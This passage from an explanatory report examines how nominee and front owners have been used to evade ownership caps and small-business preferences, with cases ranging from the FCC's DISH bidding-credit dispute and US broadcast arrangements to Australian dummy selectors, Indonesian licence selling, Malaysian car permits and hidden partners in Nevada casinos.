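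The GAO urged Congress to apply the limit to land operated as one farm, but attempts to pass such a law in the early 1990s failed. In 2000 the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the water projects, began requiring reports from operators who provide services on more than 960 acres held by trusts or companies. The rule helps officials see who runs the land, but the operator's total acreage still does not count towards the cap.

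### What auditors and judges could each establish

The GAO's job was to tell Congress whether the limit worked, so it could criticise lawful arrangements, such as the cotton farm's, that a criminal court could not have punished. Auditors can also examine a whole scheme. The Danish auditors found that officials did not check ownership dates. A trial of one group of defendants might never have revealed this weakness, since it concerned the ministry's conduct.

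The Danish auditors' powers did not extend to private agreements. A mismatch between two registers may come from a hidden owner, a careless clerk or a lawyer who filed the wrong form, and the auditors could not question the parties under oath. The police can search for the contracts and trace the payments, and defendants can contest the evidence. The Holstebro court did decide who had controlled the companies, but its finding no longer stood once the conviction was overturned, so the Danish case left no valid judgment on who controlled them.

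The trial did settle a legal question that the auditors had got wrong. Rigsrevisionen had called the three-month rule a weak sanction, but had also written that deliberately using nominees to evade the caps was a crime. Five years later, the appeal court found that exceeding the caps was not an offence under the rules in force at the time.

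## Court rulings on who controls a licence: United States spectrum and television

An American appeal court has considered the question of control that the Kjeldsen case left open. It twice upheld a finding that a large company controlled two small ones that had won radio licences. The large company's investment was public knowledge, and the dispute was over how much power an investor can have over a licence holder before regulators treat the two as one business.

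### A discount that depends on who controls the bidder

The law governing spectrum auctions requires the FCC both to give small businesses a chance and to prevent "unjust enrichment" of companies that are not really small. The FCC offers small businesses bidding credits, which are discounts on their winning bids. In Auction 97, which ran from November 2014 to January 2015, companies with average annual revenue of up to $15 million received a 25 per cent discount, and those with up to $40 million received 15 per cent. A company with the 25 per cent discount and $75 million to spend could therefore bid $100 million.

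Under its attribution rule, the FCC adds the revenue of anyone with formal or de facto control of an applicant to the applicant's own when deciding whether it qualifies for the discount. A start-up with no revenue does not qualify if a company with billions in sales makes its decisions.

Before the auction, applicants for the small-business discount only have to state their revenue under penalty of perjury. The FCC reviews the contracts behind a claim after the bidding ends, and only for winners. Bidders agree in advance to pay the full price if the FCC refuses the discount. This saves the FCC from investigating companies that win nothing, but by the time it reads the contracts, a sham small business may already have outbid genuine ones.

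To decide whether an investor has de facto control, the FCC mainly asks six questions, which come from *Intermountain Microwave*, a 1963 decision about simple microwave radio systems:

- Who runs the licence holder's daily operations?
- Who hires, supervises and dismisses its staff?
- Does it have free use of its facilities and equipment?
- Who pays its expenses?
- Who receives its revenue and profits?
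- Who makes and carries out its policy decisions?

The FCC weighs the answers together, so an investor can have control even if some of them favour the licence holder. In a 1994 decision, the FCC warned that it would treat an investor as having control if the terms of a contract, taken together, put a small company under financial pressure to sell itself to that investor. In *Baker Creek* (1998), it accepted that an investor may have a say in major decisions, such as taking on large debts or selling important assets, as long as this does not let the investor dominate the business.

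### Two new companies and $13 billion of bids

SNR Wireless was 14 days old and Northstar Wireless eight days old at the application deadline for Auction 97. Neither had officers, directors or any real revenue. DISH Network, a satellite television company with average annual revenue of more than $13 billion, indirectly owned 85 per cent of each.

The two companies together won 702 of the 1,614 licences, enough to cover the whole country. Their bids came to $13.3 billion, of which DISH financed about 98 per cent. Each claimed the 25 per cent discount, worth $3.3 billion in total. Rival bidders and several non-profit organisations objected, and in August 2015 the FCC refused the discount because DISH controlled both companies, but let them buy the licences at full price. They bought most and gave up the rest, which made them liable for default payments, and then appealed.

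In *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2017), the appeal court upheld the FCC's finding of control, in an opinion by Judge Pillard. The court had to decide whether the FCC had applied its rules reasonably, which is a lower standard than whether the judges would have reached the same conclusion.

SNR and Northstar's agreements with DISH gave them authority over their own staff, operations and equipment, but more specific clauses took most of it away. DISH was to build and run their networks, market their services under its own trademark and negotiate their contracts. The two companies could dismiss DISH for poor performance only if they proved a serious breach in arbitration, and without cause only by giving a year's notice and repaying billions of dollars at a higher interest rate. They could not pay any employee more than $200,000 a year without DISH's permission.

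The companies also had to use technology compatible with DISH's, although DISH had not yet chosen any. Pillard called the FCC's reasoning on this point relatively thin, because small operators usually have to match a larger partner's technology. The court accepted the reasoning anyway under the lenient standard of review.

### An option that made selling the only safe choice

DISH's financial terms were better evidence of control, and they constrained SNR and Northstar without DISH having to give any orders. The two companies had no payments due to DISH for the first five years, but then had only two years to repay their loans. To earn the money, they would have had to build a national network, but neither could borrow more than $25 million from anyone else. For ten years, DISH could also block the sale of either company to another buyer.

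At the end of the fifth year, each company had one 30-day chance to make DISH buy it. If the owners sold, they would get back their investment with a guaranteed return, and the company's debts would disappear. If they didn't, they would face billions in debt with almost no revenue. Five years was also the earliest that the FCC's rules let a small business sell to a large one without a penalty.

A hidden owner usually wants an option to buy the licence cheaply. SNR and Northstar instead had put options, which gave them the right to sell themselves to DISH. A put option normally protects the seller, but SNR and Northstar would likely have faced financial ruin if they hadn't sold, so DISH could expect to get the companies even though it could not require a sale. The FCC had warned about almost the same arrangement in 1994, using the example of an investor that asks for no payments for six years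 and gives the small company a single chance to sell itself instead of repaying the loan.

The bidding also suggested that the companies were not independent. They had disclosed an agreement with DISH to coordinate their bids. In round 238, SNR withdrew a bid that had been winning since round 77, which made it liable for an $11 million payment. In the next round, Northstar became the leading bidder for the same licence with a bid $11 million lower. SNR's other owners lost money and Northstar's gained, while DISH, which held 85 per cent of each company, broke even.

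SNR and Northstar replied that they had broken no bidding rule. Pillard answered that lawful behaviour can still be evidence of control, and saw no business reason for SNR to make that sacrifice if it were independent. The two companies resembled the false names in auction theory, except that everyone could see who had financed them.

### The approvals the companies had copied

SNR and Northstar had a serious defence. They had told the FCC about DISH's investment, and DISH had taken many of the contract terms from agreements that FCC staff had already accepted. Staff had earlier approved discounts for Denali Spectrum, a partner of the mobile carrier Cricket, and for Salmon PCS, a partner of Cingular. Each carrier owned 85 per cent of its partner and managed its business. Some of Denali's terms were at least as strict as DISH's. Cricket could also veto salaries above $200,000, and Denali could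 borrow only $5 million from other lenders.

The court rejected the comparison for two reasons. FCC staff had approved each application with the single word "granted", and unexplained staff decisions do not bind the commissioners. The earlier companies also had a better chance of surviving on their own. Denali had to build a network only around Chicago, not nationwide, and had ten years before its first loan payment. Cricket could refuse to buy Denali. Salmon had a detailed construction timetable and could hire another contractor at Cingular's expense if Cingular fell behind. Salmon's controlling investor also had three opportunities to sell.

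The companies did better with an argument about fair notice. An American agency may not punish someone for breaking a rule unless its regulations and earlier decisions made clear what the rule required. Pillard concluded that SNR and Northstar should have realised that the FCC might find them under DISH's control, but that they had no clear warning it would refuse to let them fix their contracts. In *ClearComm*, a 2001 case, the FCC had allowed a company with a similar problem to renegotiate. The court therefore told the FCC to give SNR and Northstar the same opportunity.

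The FCC objected that second chances would encourage bidders to ignore the rules, because a company could give its investor full control, claim the discount and change the contract only if the FCC noticed. The court said the FCC could refuse second chances as long as it announced this clearly beforehand.

### The second set of contracts

By June 2018, SNR and Northstar had revised their agreements. They ended DISH's management contracts, took control of their own pay decisions and converted most of their debt into preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend. In November 2020 the FCC again found that DISH controlled them, although it accepted that they had fixed some of the problems.

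| Control factor | FCC's finding on the first contracts | FCC's finding on the revised contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Daily operations | DISH managed nearly everything | Better, but not fully resolved |
| Staff | DISH had a veto over high salaries and chose a key manager | Resolved |
| Facilities and equipment | DISH controlled the choice of technology | Resolved |
| Finance | DISH supplied nearly all the money and limited other borrowing | DISH could veto significant debt and capped its own lending |
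| Revenue and profit | The companies had to repay billions to DISH before making a profit | Each owed $500 million, plus 8% dividends on billions in preferred shares |
| Policy decisions | DISH controlled all the essential ones | DISH could block the loans and leases that the companies' plans required |

Judge Millett's opinion in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022) upheld the Commission's second refusal. The companies could now hire whom they liked, but they still depended on DISH for money. The new contracts also gave DISH a new power to block the companies, for any reason, from leasing out their spectrum, which the companies' own expert had named as one of the main ways they could survive without selling to DISH.

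The put options remained. Each company now had two 90-day periods, starting in 2020 and 2021, when it could make DISH buy it at a generous price. The FCC's rules also set a 2021 deadline for each company to offer service to 40 per cent of the population in its licence areas. A company that missed it would have to reach 75 per cent by 2025 or lose its licences. The companies' loans were also due in 2025. A sale to any other buyer would have made billions payable to DISH immediately. The FCC found no sign that either company had tried to earn money from its spectrum.

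The revised contracts were also suspiciously alike. Northstar had owed DISH almost $2 billion more than SNR had, yet both ended up with debts of exactly $500 million. The companies said they had responded in the same way because the FCC had raised the same objections to both. Millett pointed out that the shared objections could explain similar clauses but not identical debts.

The court did find that the FCC was wrong to say the companies were still bound by business plans they had prepared under DISH's supervision, since those plans had expired. The error did not change the outcome, because the FCC's conclusion rested mainly on DISH's power over finance and the pressure to sell.

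SNR and Northstar again argued that they had lacked fair notice. This time they lost, because the FCC's 2015 decision and the court's 2017 opinion had both discussed their contracts in detail. They pointed out that FCC staff had approved, again without explanation, a discount for Advantage Spectrum, a bidder in the same auction that also had a large investor and restrictive contracts. The court's answer was consistent with its 2017 ruling, but it would not help another investor work out which terms the FCC accepts.

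DISH bought nearly all of Northstar's remaining common shares in late 2020, and SNR's shareholders exercised their right to sell in 2021. The FCC had predicted this. These events don't conclusively prove that the original contracts forced a sale, because by then the companies had also lost a $3.3 billion discount they had counted on.

### Disputed control and secret ownership

SNR and Northstar were nominees in the sense that DISH controlled them, but the FCC concluded in 2015 that they had disclosed their ownership and their agreements with DISH, and had misunderstood how the rules applied.

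Because the companies had disclosed their loans and options, the FCC could decide the case from documents. It could calculate when the loans fell due and see that the sale option came first. If the companies had kept these agreements secret, the FCC would have seen two new bidders with unexplained money, and it would have needed an informant or an investigation to apply the same legal test for control.

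Disclosure of who controls each bidder also affects how concentrated the licences appear. The list of winners showed SNR with 22 per cent of the licences in the auction and Northstar with 21 per cent. Counting the licences by who controlled them gives DISH 43.5 per cent. The FCC was willing to let the companies keep all the licences if they paid full price, so its decision protected a discount for small firms but did not limit how much spectrum DISH could control.

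### The returned licences and the lawsuits

SNR and Northstar gave up about 200 licences, for which they had bid $3.4 billion. Under the auction rules, a winner that defaults owes any shortfall when the FCC resells the licence, plus 15 per cent of the original or the new price, whichever is lower. The two companies made interim payments of about $516 million.

The new auction began on 2 June 2026. EchoStar, which now owns DISH, had sued over the auction rules but settled with the FCC in May. The FCC counted the earlier payment towards any shortfall, so EchoStar would owe more only if the bids came to less than $2.9 billion, according to Neenan's *AWS-3 Re-Auction Clears $2.9 Billion* (2026). Bidding passed that level on 16 June. SatNews' *$3.57 Billion Milestone* (2026) reported a final total of $3.57 billion. The government received slightly more than the 2015 bids, before adjusting for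 inflation, but waited over ten years for the sale.

In hindsight, the companies had risked about $0.5 billion in default payments for a discount of $3.3 billion. If nothing else had been at stake, claiming the discount would have been profitable unless the chance of refusal exceeded 87 per cent. Nobody could have known in 2014 how much the returned licences would fetch, and a lower resale price would have increased the loss. Even so, on these figures, the FCC appears to have been right to worry about bidders' incentives.

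In May 2015, Vermont National Telephone, whose subsidiary also took part in the auction, filed a separate lawsuit alleging that the companies did not disclose all their agreements and understandings with DISH. It sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private party sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. Vermont National is seeking about $10 billion, three times the discount. A district court dismissed the case in 2021, but an appeal court revived it in 2022.

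The government now wants the case to end. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Response to Relator's Objections to Magistrate Judge Upadhyaya's Report* (2025) cites a lack of evidence, no apparent damages and the burden on government agencies. The FCC never granted the discount, which makes it hard to show that the government lost money. Vermont National had obtained thousands of documents and questioned 25 witnesses, but the government thought this evidence only repeated what the companies had already disclosed.

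A magistrate judge recommended dismissal in April 2025. The district judge had not ruled when EchoStar prepared its report for the quarter ending 30 June 2026. A dismissal would not show that DISH had no secret agreements, because the magistrate judge considered only whether the government had reasonable grounds for ending the case.

In a similar lawsuit, two telecoms lawyers allege that Array Digital Infrastructure, formerly the mobile carrier UScellular, used sham small companies to obtain $113 million in discounts. Array denies wrongdoing. The parties will gather evidence until March 2028, according to *Array Whistleblower Case not Wrapping Up Any Time Soon* (Neenan, 2026). If the allegations are true, the government's loss will be easier to show than in the DISH case, because Array's partners received the discounts.

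### Large carriers in an auction reserved for small firms

Partnerships with large companies can also hurt the small bidders that a scheme is meant to help. In Auction 35, which ended in January 2001, the FCC reserved some mobile licences for small businesses and let anyone bid for the rest. Large carriers could not bid for the reserved licences themselves, but they could finance eligible partners. Cingular financed Salmon in this way, and DISH later borrowed from Salmon's contracts.

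Suppose two independent small firms value a closed licence at $30 million and $40 million. If they are the only bidders, the second firm wins and pays a little over $30 million. If a national carrier that would pay $60 million backs a partner, the partner wins for just over $40 million. The government earns more, but no independent small firm gets the licence. If the carrier's partner values the licence at only $38 million, the second small firm still wins but pays about $8 million more.

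The economists Peter Cramton, Allan Ingraham and Hal Singer compared prices in the closed and open parts of Auction 35 and concluded that the large carriers' partners had pushed up prices in the closed part. The partnerships did not have to be secret to have this effect. The price comparison has to separate the partners' effect from the quality of the licences, since carriers would have been most interested in the valuable ones.

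### Television stations with someone else's staff

The United States also caps ownership of television stations. A broadcaster may not own stations that together reach more than 39 per cent of the country's television households, under a formula that counts some stations at half their reach. Other rules limit how many it may own in one local market. A broadcaster near a limit can sign a shared-service contract with a partner company that holds another station's licence. The broadcaster may then provide the partner's staff and news programmes, sell its advertising, guarantee its loans and hold an option to buy the station.

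Nexstar, one of the largest station owners, has such an arrangement with Mission Broadcasting. In March 2024 the FCC concluded that Nexstar actually controlled WPIX, a New York station that Mission had bought in 2020. Counting WPIX would put Nexstar over the national cap. The FCC proposed fines of about $1.2 million for Nexstar and $612,000 for Mission. It also told the companies either to sell the station to an independent owner or to transfer it to Nexstar, which would then have to sell enough other stations to comply. Nexstar disputed the finding. The order to sell was a much greater threat than the fines because it would end the arrangement.

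Sinclair, another large broadcaster, has a similar partner in Cunningham Broadcasting. Trusts for Sinclair's controlling family long held most of Cunningham's shares. In 2001, when Cunningham was called Glencairn, the FCC fined each company $40,000 because Sinclair had taken control of Glencairn without permission. In 2020 Sinclair paid $48 million to settle several investigations. One concerned its failed merger with Tribune Media, as part of which it had planned to sell stations to buyers with close ties to Sinclair, including Cunningham.

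In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that generally prevented a broadcaster from owning two of the four most-watched stations in a local market. The court kept the general limit of two stations per market. Where the rule it struck down was the only obstacle, a broadcaster can now buy its partner's station openly. Local control would be as concentrated as before, but the licence records would show that one company controls both stations.

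## Historians' accounts of land selection, import licences and casinos

Historians can follow a nominee arrangement for decades, from the rule that prompted it to the change that made it unprofitable or unnecessary, while court cases usually show it at one moment. The historians' accounts are good evidence of how fronting worked and what happened after each reform, but not of how common it was.

### Small farms on the sheep runs

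By 1860 pastoralists held much of south-eastern Australia's grazing land on cheap leases from the Crown. People called them squatters because the first of them had settled without permission. The gold rushes had brought in a large population, many of whom wanted farms. In 1861 the politician John Robertson steered two land laws through the parliament of New South Wales. The laws let anyone select between 40 and 320 acres of Crown land, even on a leased sheep run and before a surveyor had measured it. The price was £1 an acre, with a quarter due at once, and the selector had to live on the land.

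Good water was scarcer than land, and a selector who took the creek frontage could make the dry country behind it useless to everyone else. A pastoralist therefore needed to own only the best-placed blocks to keep control of a run. He could not lawfully select them all himself, so many pastoralists paid other people, known as dummies, to do it. The dummy selected a block with the pastoralist's money, declared that he lived there and later signed over the title.

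Some of the dummies were children. Until 1875 the law set no minimum age for selectors, and Shann's *An Economic History of Australia* (1930) mentions a selection in the name of an unborn child. According to *The new Land Bill*, a local history page, one unmarried pastoralist admitted borrowing about seven of his employees' children for a day to select an extra 2,000 acres, paying a small fee and giving them tea and cake.

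Stuart (1999), in *Squatting Landscapes in South-Eastern Australia (1820-1895)*, traced the method on a single run, Cuppacumbalong, near what is now Canberra. Leopold Fane de Salis used his family and dummies to select the river flats, the most valuable part of the run. Holding them let him isolate hostile selectors and make room for friendly ones. De Salis sat in the colony's upper house, where he helped shape the land laws he was evading. Stuart worked from purchase records, a family diary and the landscape. This evidence makes a strong case about one family but not about pastoralists in general.

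Officials in the field looked for simpler clues. In the 1870s W. B. Simpson, a surveyor working near Dubbo, suspected that a selector was a front for the station owner if the selector worked for the station, or if the block contained a dam or sheep yard that the owner had built. His test would have missed a front with neither connection.

### Auctions, reserves and disloyal dummies

Dummies could also cause trouble for the men who hired them. Shann cites an 1865 pamphlet by "Doodledum Dummy" that explained how a dummy might extract money from his employer. Pastoralists therefore preferred to buy land at government auctions, where they could usually outbid anyone else. They could also buy land on which they had made improvements, some of them fictitious, or get officials to reserve water frontages from selection.

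The mix varied a good deal between stations, so any one station is a poor guide to how much dummy selectors mattered overall. On a 48,000-acre station on the Liverpool Plains, 108 of the 112 selectors were working for the station. They obtained 18,111 acres for it, while genuine settlers got 321. But on a station of nearly 155,000 acres near Dubbo, dummy selections covered only 6 per cent of the land and the grazing rights attached to them another 3 per cent, while official reserves covered 20 per cent.

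Pastoralists also had a defensive reason for using nominees. Once a pastoralist had begun an expensive dam, a selector could put down a deposit of about £10 on the land around it and then demand to be bought out, in one case for £700. *The New South Wales Land System*, an 1883 article in New Zealand's *Daily Telegraph*, summarised an official inquiry that blamed such blackmail for driving pastoralists to secure their land by every means they had. That explanation was convenient for the pastoralists, but the law did allow a stranger to take over another man's dam.

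### Who ended up with the land

Two commissioners, Augustus Morris and George Ranken, conducted the inquiry. By 1883, people had made 129,571 selections covering 15.4 million acres, yet the area under crops had grown by only about 330,000 acres in 20 years. Fewer than 20,000 selectors were still living on their land. Ninety-six landholders owned eight million acres in 1881, an average of more than 80,000 acres each.

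Morris and Ranken also estimated how many selectors were genuine. Shann reports their figures as fractions, which convert to the following percentages.

| Type of selector | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Dummies working for a pastoralist | 30% |
| Graziers who used dummies or their own children to get enough land | 20% |
| Farmers with enough capital to farm well | 5% |
| Farmers who managed fairly well through persistence | 15% |
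| Poor selectors who failed and often drifted into acting as dummies | 25% |
| Blackmailers who wanted to be bought out | 2.5% |
| People who cut the timber and gave up the land | 2.5% |

The first two groups affected ownership differently. A dummy for a pastoralist helped preserve a run of tens of thousands of acres. A family that selected in its children's names might put together 3,000 acres, often the amount it needed to make a living. The inquiry thought that an inland farm required 2,560 acres, eight times the largest selection the 1861 law allowed. In the New England district, owners had merged 4,405 selections into 1,560 holdings by 1883, an average of fewer than three each. A higher cap would have let such families expand lawfully but would not have satisfied someone who wanted a whole sheep run.

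The percentages are not very reliable, because both commissioners were pastoralists, the government wanted a case for a new land law, and nobody published the testimony they collected. *The new Land Bill* cites another estimate, that only a third of about 62,000 selections were genuine. This may or may not agree with the commissioners' table, depending on how one classifies families who used their children's names and poor selectors who failed. Neither estimate shows how much land the dummies obtained.

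Historians also disagree about whether the laws failed. Shann thought they had been a disaster for small farming and had also damaged public morals, because settlers of all ages became used to perjury. Later historians have judged the laws less harshly. Clarence Karr gave a 1974 article the subtitle "The Success of Free Selection in New South Wales", and Bill Gammage found a good deal of genuine settlement in the Riverina, which Shann had treated as one of the worst regions. Results differed by district. Dairy farmers did well on the river flats around Bega, on the coast, while around Deniliquin, in the dry interior, only 244 of 1,426 selectors remained after 17 years. Some of those who left had been dummies, but drought also drove out honest farmers, so the number of departures can't be used to measure fronting.

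The pastoralists got the land but paid heavily for it. They had been renting grass for about a halfpenny an acre. Shann calculates that if they borrowed to buy the same land at £1 an acre, the interest came to between 1 and 1½ shillings an acre, or 24 to 36 times the rent. The Treasury received the purchase money and the banks received the interest. Many of the big sheep owners were ruined when wool prices fell and drought came in the 1890s. The National Museum of Australia's *Robertson Land Acts* adds that the laws accelerated the dispossession of Aboriginal people by increasing sales of land that the Crown had taken without recognising any prior owner.

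New South Wales left its system largely unchanged until 1884. Selectors wanted to keep their chance of getting land, while pastoralists expected to win any contest that depended on money. Ministers could decide which blocks went to auction, and land sales let them avoid unpopular taxes. The inquiry noted that the surest way to get business done at the lands office was to hire a member of parliament as an agent. The 1884 law moved much of the administration to local land boards, but by then the best grazing country in many districts was already private property.

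### Three years before the title

The neighbouring colony of Victoria changed its laws sooner, so the order of events there is more informative. In 1862 Charles Gavan Duffy, the minister responsible, set aside areas for farmers in blocks of up to 640 acres. If several people wanted the same block, they drew lots. The buyer had to fence the boundary, build a house or cultivate a tenth of the land. But if the buyer sold the block, the government could not enforce these conditions against the new owner, and anyone could select another block the following year.

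Applicants drew lots to decide who was first in line for a block, but the draw had no effect on who kept it. Pastoralists bought through agents and dummies, and Duffy complained that the people he had meant to help had sold their inheritance for "some paltry bribe". Buyers took up 800,000 acres within a week. By the time a new government suspended the law, 100 men had obtained 930,000 of the 1,423,000 acres sold (about 65 per cent), an average of 9,300 acres each, or more than 14 full-sized blocks.

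In 1865 another minister, James Macpherson Grant, changed the law so that selectors at first received only a lease, which they could convert into ownership after living on the land and improving it for three years. A dummy now had to spend three years on a farm or convince an inspector that he had. Settlers took up three million acres under the new law, and the area under cultivation grew from 416,000 to 680,000 acres. An 1869 law extended this system of leases to unsurveyed land, where settlers selected another 11 million acres. Dummying came to light around Echuca, but a special land board curbed it. Shann concludes that the three-year lease worked.

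The order of events supports him, but it doesn't separate the lease's effect from that of other changes. Pastoralists had already bought most of the rich western district, so they had less reason to compete for what remained. New harvesting machines were also making wheat more profitable on the drier plains, which would have attracted real farmers under almost any land law.

Minchinton (2015) reports in *Reading the Papers* that even after Grant's laws had closed the loopholes, genuine selectors often sold or abandoned their farms, and large landowners bought them. The results were poor enough that the colony set up a Royal Commission in 1878. An honest farmer may still sell after a bad harvest, even if a waiting period can stop people from holding land for someone else at the outset.

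Minchinton thinks the officials who ran the system mattered more than the wording of the law. She studied the Otways, a wet, heavily forested area where about 1,000 people took up land in the 1880s and 1890s. Their grazing leases required them to fence the whole boundary within three years, but the forest was so thick that some selectors could not even walk the boundary. A block of 320 acres needed about three miles of fence, but in 1891 a clerk accepted an eighth of a mile. The department invented a category, "substantial compliance", for selectors who had paid their rent and done a reasonable amount of other work.

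A forester named T. T. Duncan visited many of the blocks and reported what he saw. He asked for patience with families who were busy clearing trees, but recommended action against others who he thought were holding their land for speculation. Visiting was better than checking a form, because an honest settler without a fence could still show him a hillside of felled trees. It also gave him and the clerks a lot of discretion. Because they were judging effort, a dummy who worked hard for his employer might have satisfied them too.

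### Indonesia's licence sellers

When Indonesia became independent, Dutch and ethnic Chinese firms dominated its import trade. In 1950 the government launched the Benteng ("fortress") programme to build up an indigenous business class. Under it, only indigenous Indonesians could get licences to import certain goods. Foreign currency was scarce, and a licence let its holder buy it at the official rate, well below its market value, and sell the imported goods at home for much more than they had cost.

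Many of the new importers had little capital and no experience. Established traders, often of Chinese descent, had both but could not get licences. The simplest solution was for the licensed importer to sell the permit outright for cash. In a longer arrangement, the two set up a business in which the licensed partner dealt with officials and the excluded partner supplied the money and ran the trade. Indonesians called this an Ali-Baba firm, with "Ali" standing for the indigenous partner and "Baba" for the Chinese one. Some of these firms were real partnerships, and the nickname unfairly implied that they were fronts.

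Importers who sold their licences had little need for the loans and options that bind a nominee over many years, because each permit covered particular shipments and the seller had nothing valuable to withhold once the goods arrived. Sellers also needed no warehouse or staff, so people called them "briefcase" importers. The number of qualified firms grew from about 250 at the start to more than 4,000 by 1954, and many had friends in the governing parties.

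The growing list may have made the import trade look more open than it was, but no official count of the buyers exists, so historians can't calculate how concentrated the trade became.

Accounts also differ on how to judge the programme. Richard Robison, in *Indonesia: The Rise of Capital* (1986), saw it as producing politically connected licence brokers. Sumitro Djojohadikusumo, the economist and minister most closely associated with the programme, later defended it. He had expected most recipients to be parasites but hoped that perhaps three in ten would become real entrepreneurs. A few strong indigenous firms did emerge in the port city of Surabaya, but they count in the programme's favour only if they would have failed without it, which is hard to know.

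Enforcement against individual sellers did not end the practice. In 1955 the government dropped the ethnic distinction between importers and demanded large advance payments, which people without capital could not make. It formally abandoned the programme in 1957. Traders who had been excluded no longer needed an indigenous partner to obtain a licence, at least under that scheme. The reform also gave up the original aim of favouring indigenous importers, much as auctioning America's timberland in large tracts would have given up the original aim of that policy.

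### Malaysia publishes the names

Malaysia created a similar privilege in 1970. Companies needed an Approved Permit from the trade ministry to import a vehicle, and the government used the permits to bring Malays and other indigenous groups (Bumiputera) into the motor trade. The permits were valuable because the country protected its own car industry and limited imports. Some holders built real dealerships, while others sold their permits to traders who could not get them from the ministry, reportedly for tens of thousands of ringgit per car.

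For decades the public did not know who received the permits. In 2005 Mahathir Mohamad, a former prime minister who was then an adviser to the national carmaker Proton, complained that imports were undercutting it and demanded to know who was bringing them in. The government released the names that summer. A few businessmen, including former trade ministry officials, controlled companies that had received a very large share of the permits. Newspapers called these businessmen the "AP kings".

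The disclosure showed that permits were concentrated, but mostly not through nominees. The businessmen owned the companies under their own names, and the ministry knew who they were when it granted the permits. Before the disclosure, no public list had added together the permits of companies with the same owner. The disclosed list could not show which holders had resold their permits, or to whom. Some of the small recipients may well have been fronts for traders who did not appear on it.

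The scandal led the government to announce in 2006 that it would phase out the permits. From 2010 it charged 10,000 ringgit for each one, which moved part of the licence rent to the Treasury. It then postponed the deadlines for ending the system. Unlike Indonesia, Malaysia kept the preference and tried to make it less profitable. By 2010 the holders were established firms with employees and political allies, so abolishing the scheme would have been politically harder than in its early years.

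### Hidden partners in Nevada's casinos

Nevada legalised casino gambling in 1931 and began issuing state licences in 1945. It did not fix the number of casinos, so licences were not scarce in the way import permits were, but there were few acceptable owners with money. Ordinary banks would not lend to casinos, and many people with both capital and experience had made their money in illegal gambling elsewhere. The state accepted some of them and refused those whose criminal ties were too obvious.

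People who could not get a casino licence invested through licence holders. These hidden partners held "points", or percentage shares of the profits, that did not appear in the licence file. They were paid through the skim, in which employees removed cash before the official count and couriers carried it to the partners in other cities. The skim also avoided tax. Because it left no dividend or loan payment in the accounts, an auditor who compared the books with the licence file might find no discrepancy.

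The state responded by examining applicants more closely. It created the Gaming Control Board in 1955 and, in 1959, a separate commission to make the final decisions. Applicants had to prove that they were suitable, open their finances to investigators and explain where their money came from. In 1960 the board also began a list of people whom casinos had to keep out, which became known as the Black Book. Ronald Farrell and Carole Case argue in *The Black Book and the Mob* (1995) that the list did more to protect the industry's reputation than to remove organised crime, and that it singled out Italian Americans.

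Every shareholder in a casino company had to pass suitability checks to get a licence. This was practical for ten partners but impossible for a company with thousands of shareholders trading on a stock exchange, so a rule meant to exclude criminals also excluded the hotel chains that could have replaced their money. Laws passed in 1967 and 1969 let public companies own casinos if their directors, managers and large shareholders passed the checks. The billionaire Howard Hughes had already begun buying casinos in 1967 as a sole owner, and Hilton followed a few years later.

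### Corporate money or federal prosecutors?

In *Neon Metropolis* (2002), the historian Hal Rothman gives great weight to the corporate ownership laws. Once casinos could raise money on the stock market, and later from banks, they no longer needed a gangster's cash or connections. In terms of the profit condition, the laws created a lawful substitute. Existing owners also had reputable buyers willing to pay well, so a hidden partner could profit by selling out.

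The best-known front, however, came after those laws. In 1974 Allen Glick, a young property developer with a clean record, bought the company that owned the Stardust and Fremont casinos. He borrowed more than $60 million for the purchase from a pension fund of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union. Crime bosses in several Midwestern cities had influence over the fund's trustees and expected control of the casinos in return for the loan. Glick later testified that he had given relatives of a Milwaukee crime boss an option to buy half of his company for a token sum. Frank Rosenthal, a gambling expert with ties to organised crime in Chicago, ran much of the business without the licence his role required.

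Glick passed the suitability investigation because the investigators were looking mainly at him. The loan was public, but it rested on an undisclosed understanding. In 1976 state agents found that scales at the Stardust had been under-weighing coins to hide part of the skim, and the state refused Rosenthal a licence. Neither step identified everyone sharing the proceeds. Identifying them took FBI wiretaps, which recorded the bosses in Kansas City discussing the money, and evidence from insiders, including Glick. Federal juries convicted leading figures in 1983 over skimming at the Tropicana and in 1986 over skimming at the Stardust and its sister casinos.

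These dates make it hard to credit the corporate laws alone. The laws did not stop the pension fund from supplying capital to owners whom public investors might have avoided. Federal pressure forced the fund to hand its investments to outside managers in 1977, which may have mattered as much as the convictions. Replacing the licensed owner was not enough either. Glick sold in 1979, and the state later accused the Stardust's next operators of skimming too. They gave up their licences and paid a $3 million fine.

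Although the prosecutors succeeded, the most plausible reading is that lawful money reduced the demand for hidden partners and the prosecutions removed some of those who remained. By the time of the trials, public companies already owned many of the large casinos, and their shareholders and lenders expected audited accounts. If casinos had still depended on hidden partners for capital, others would probably have replaced the defendants.

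Nobody knows how many casinos had hidden partners at any given time, because the FBI eavesdropped on only a few groups of suspects and found the casinos those groups were skimming.

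## Tracing the owners behind trawler and cannabis licences

The FBI needed wiretaps to identify the hidden partners in Nevada's casinos. Journalists and campaign groups can't use wiretaps, so they compare records from different authorities. A company that hides its control of a licence in one country may declare it in another, for example to qualify for a subsidy or to satisfy its shareholders. Investigators have used this method on Ghana's trawlers, most of which appear to belong to Chinese companies. American cannabis regulators can demand the contracts behind a licence, but they have to decide which contracts amount to ownership.

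### Following a ship through the registers

Ships are easier to trace than most licensed businesses because many carry a number from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency. The number stays the same when a ship changes its name, flag or owner. An investigator can use it to find the registered owner, look that company up in its home register, and continue up the chain of owners until reaching a person or a register closed to the public.

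C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 19 Belize-flagged tuna boats through registered owners in Vanuatu and a parent company in Panama to a single company in Taiwan. Of the four jurisdictions, only Taiwan publishes the names of shareholders. The group also found 30 Vanuatu-flagged fishing and cargo ships with declared Chinese owners, and at least 22 more with Mandarin names and similar histories but no declared parent company, for a potential total of 52 Chinese-owned ships. The evidence for the 22 is much weaker, because a name and a registration date don't show who owns a ship.

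The common signs of hidden ownership differ a good deal in strength. Shared addresses, directors and telephone numbers can link companies that claim to be independent, but hundreds of unrelated companies may share an address because they use the same accountant. Interviews can reveal facts that don't appear in filings. A crew member can say who gives the orders and pays the wages, though usually not who owns the shares. A former business partner may know about a side agreement but may also have a grudge.

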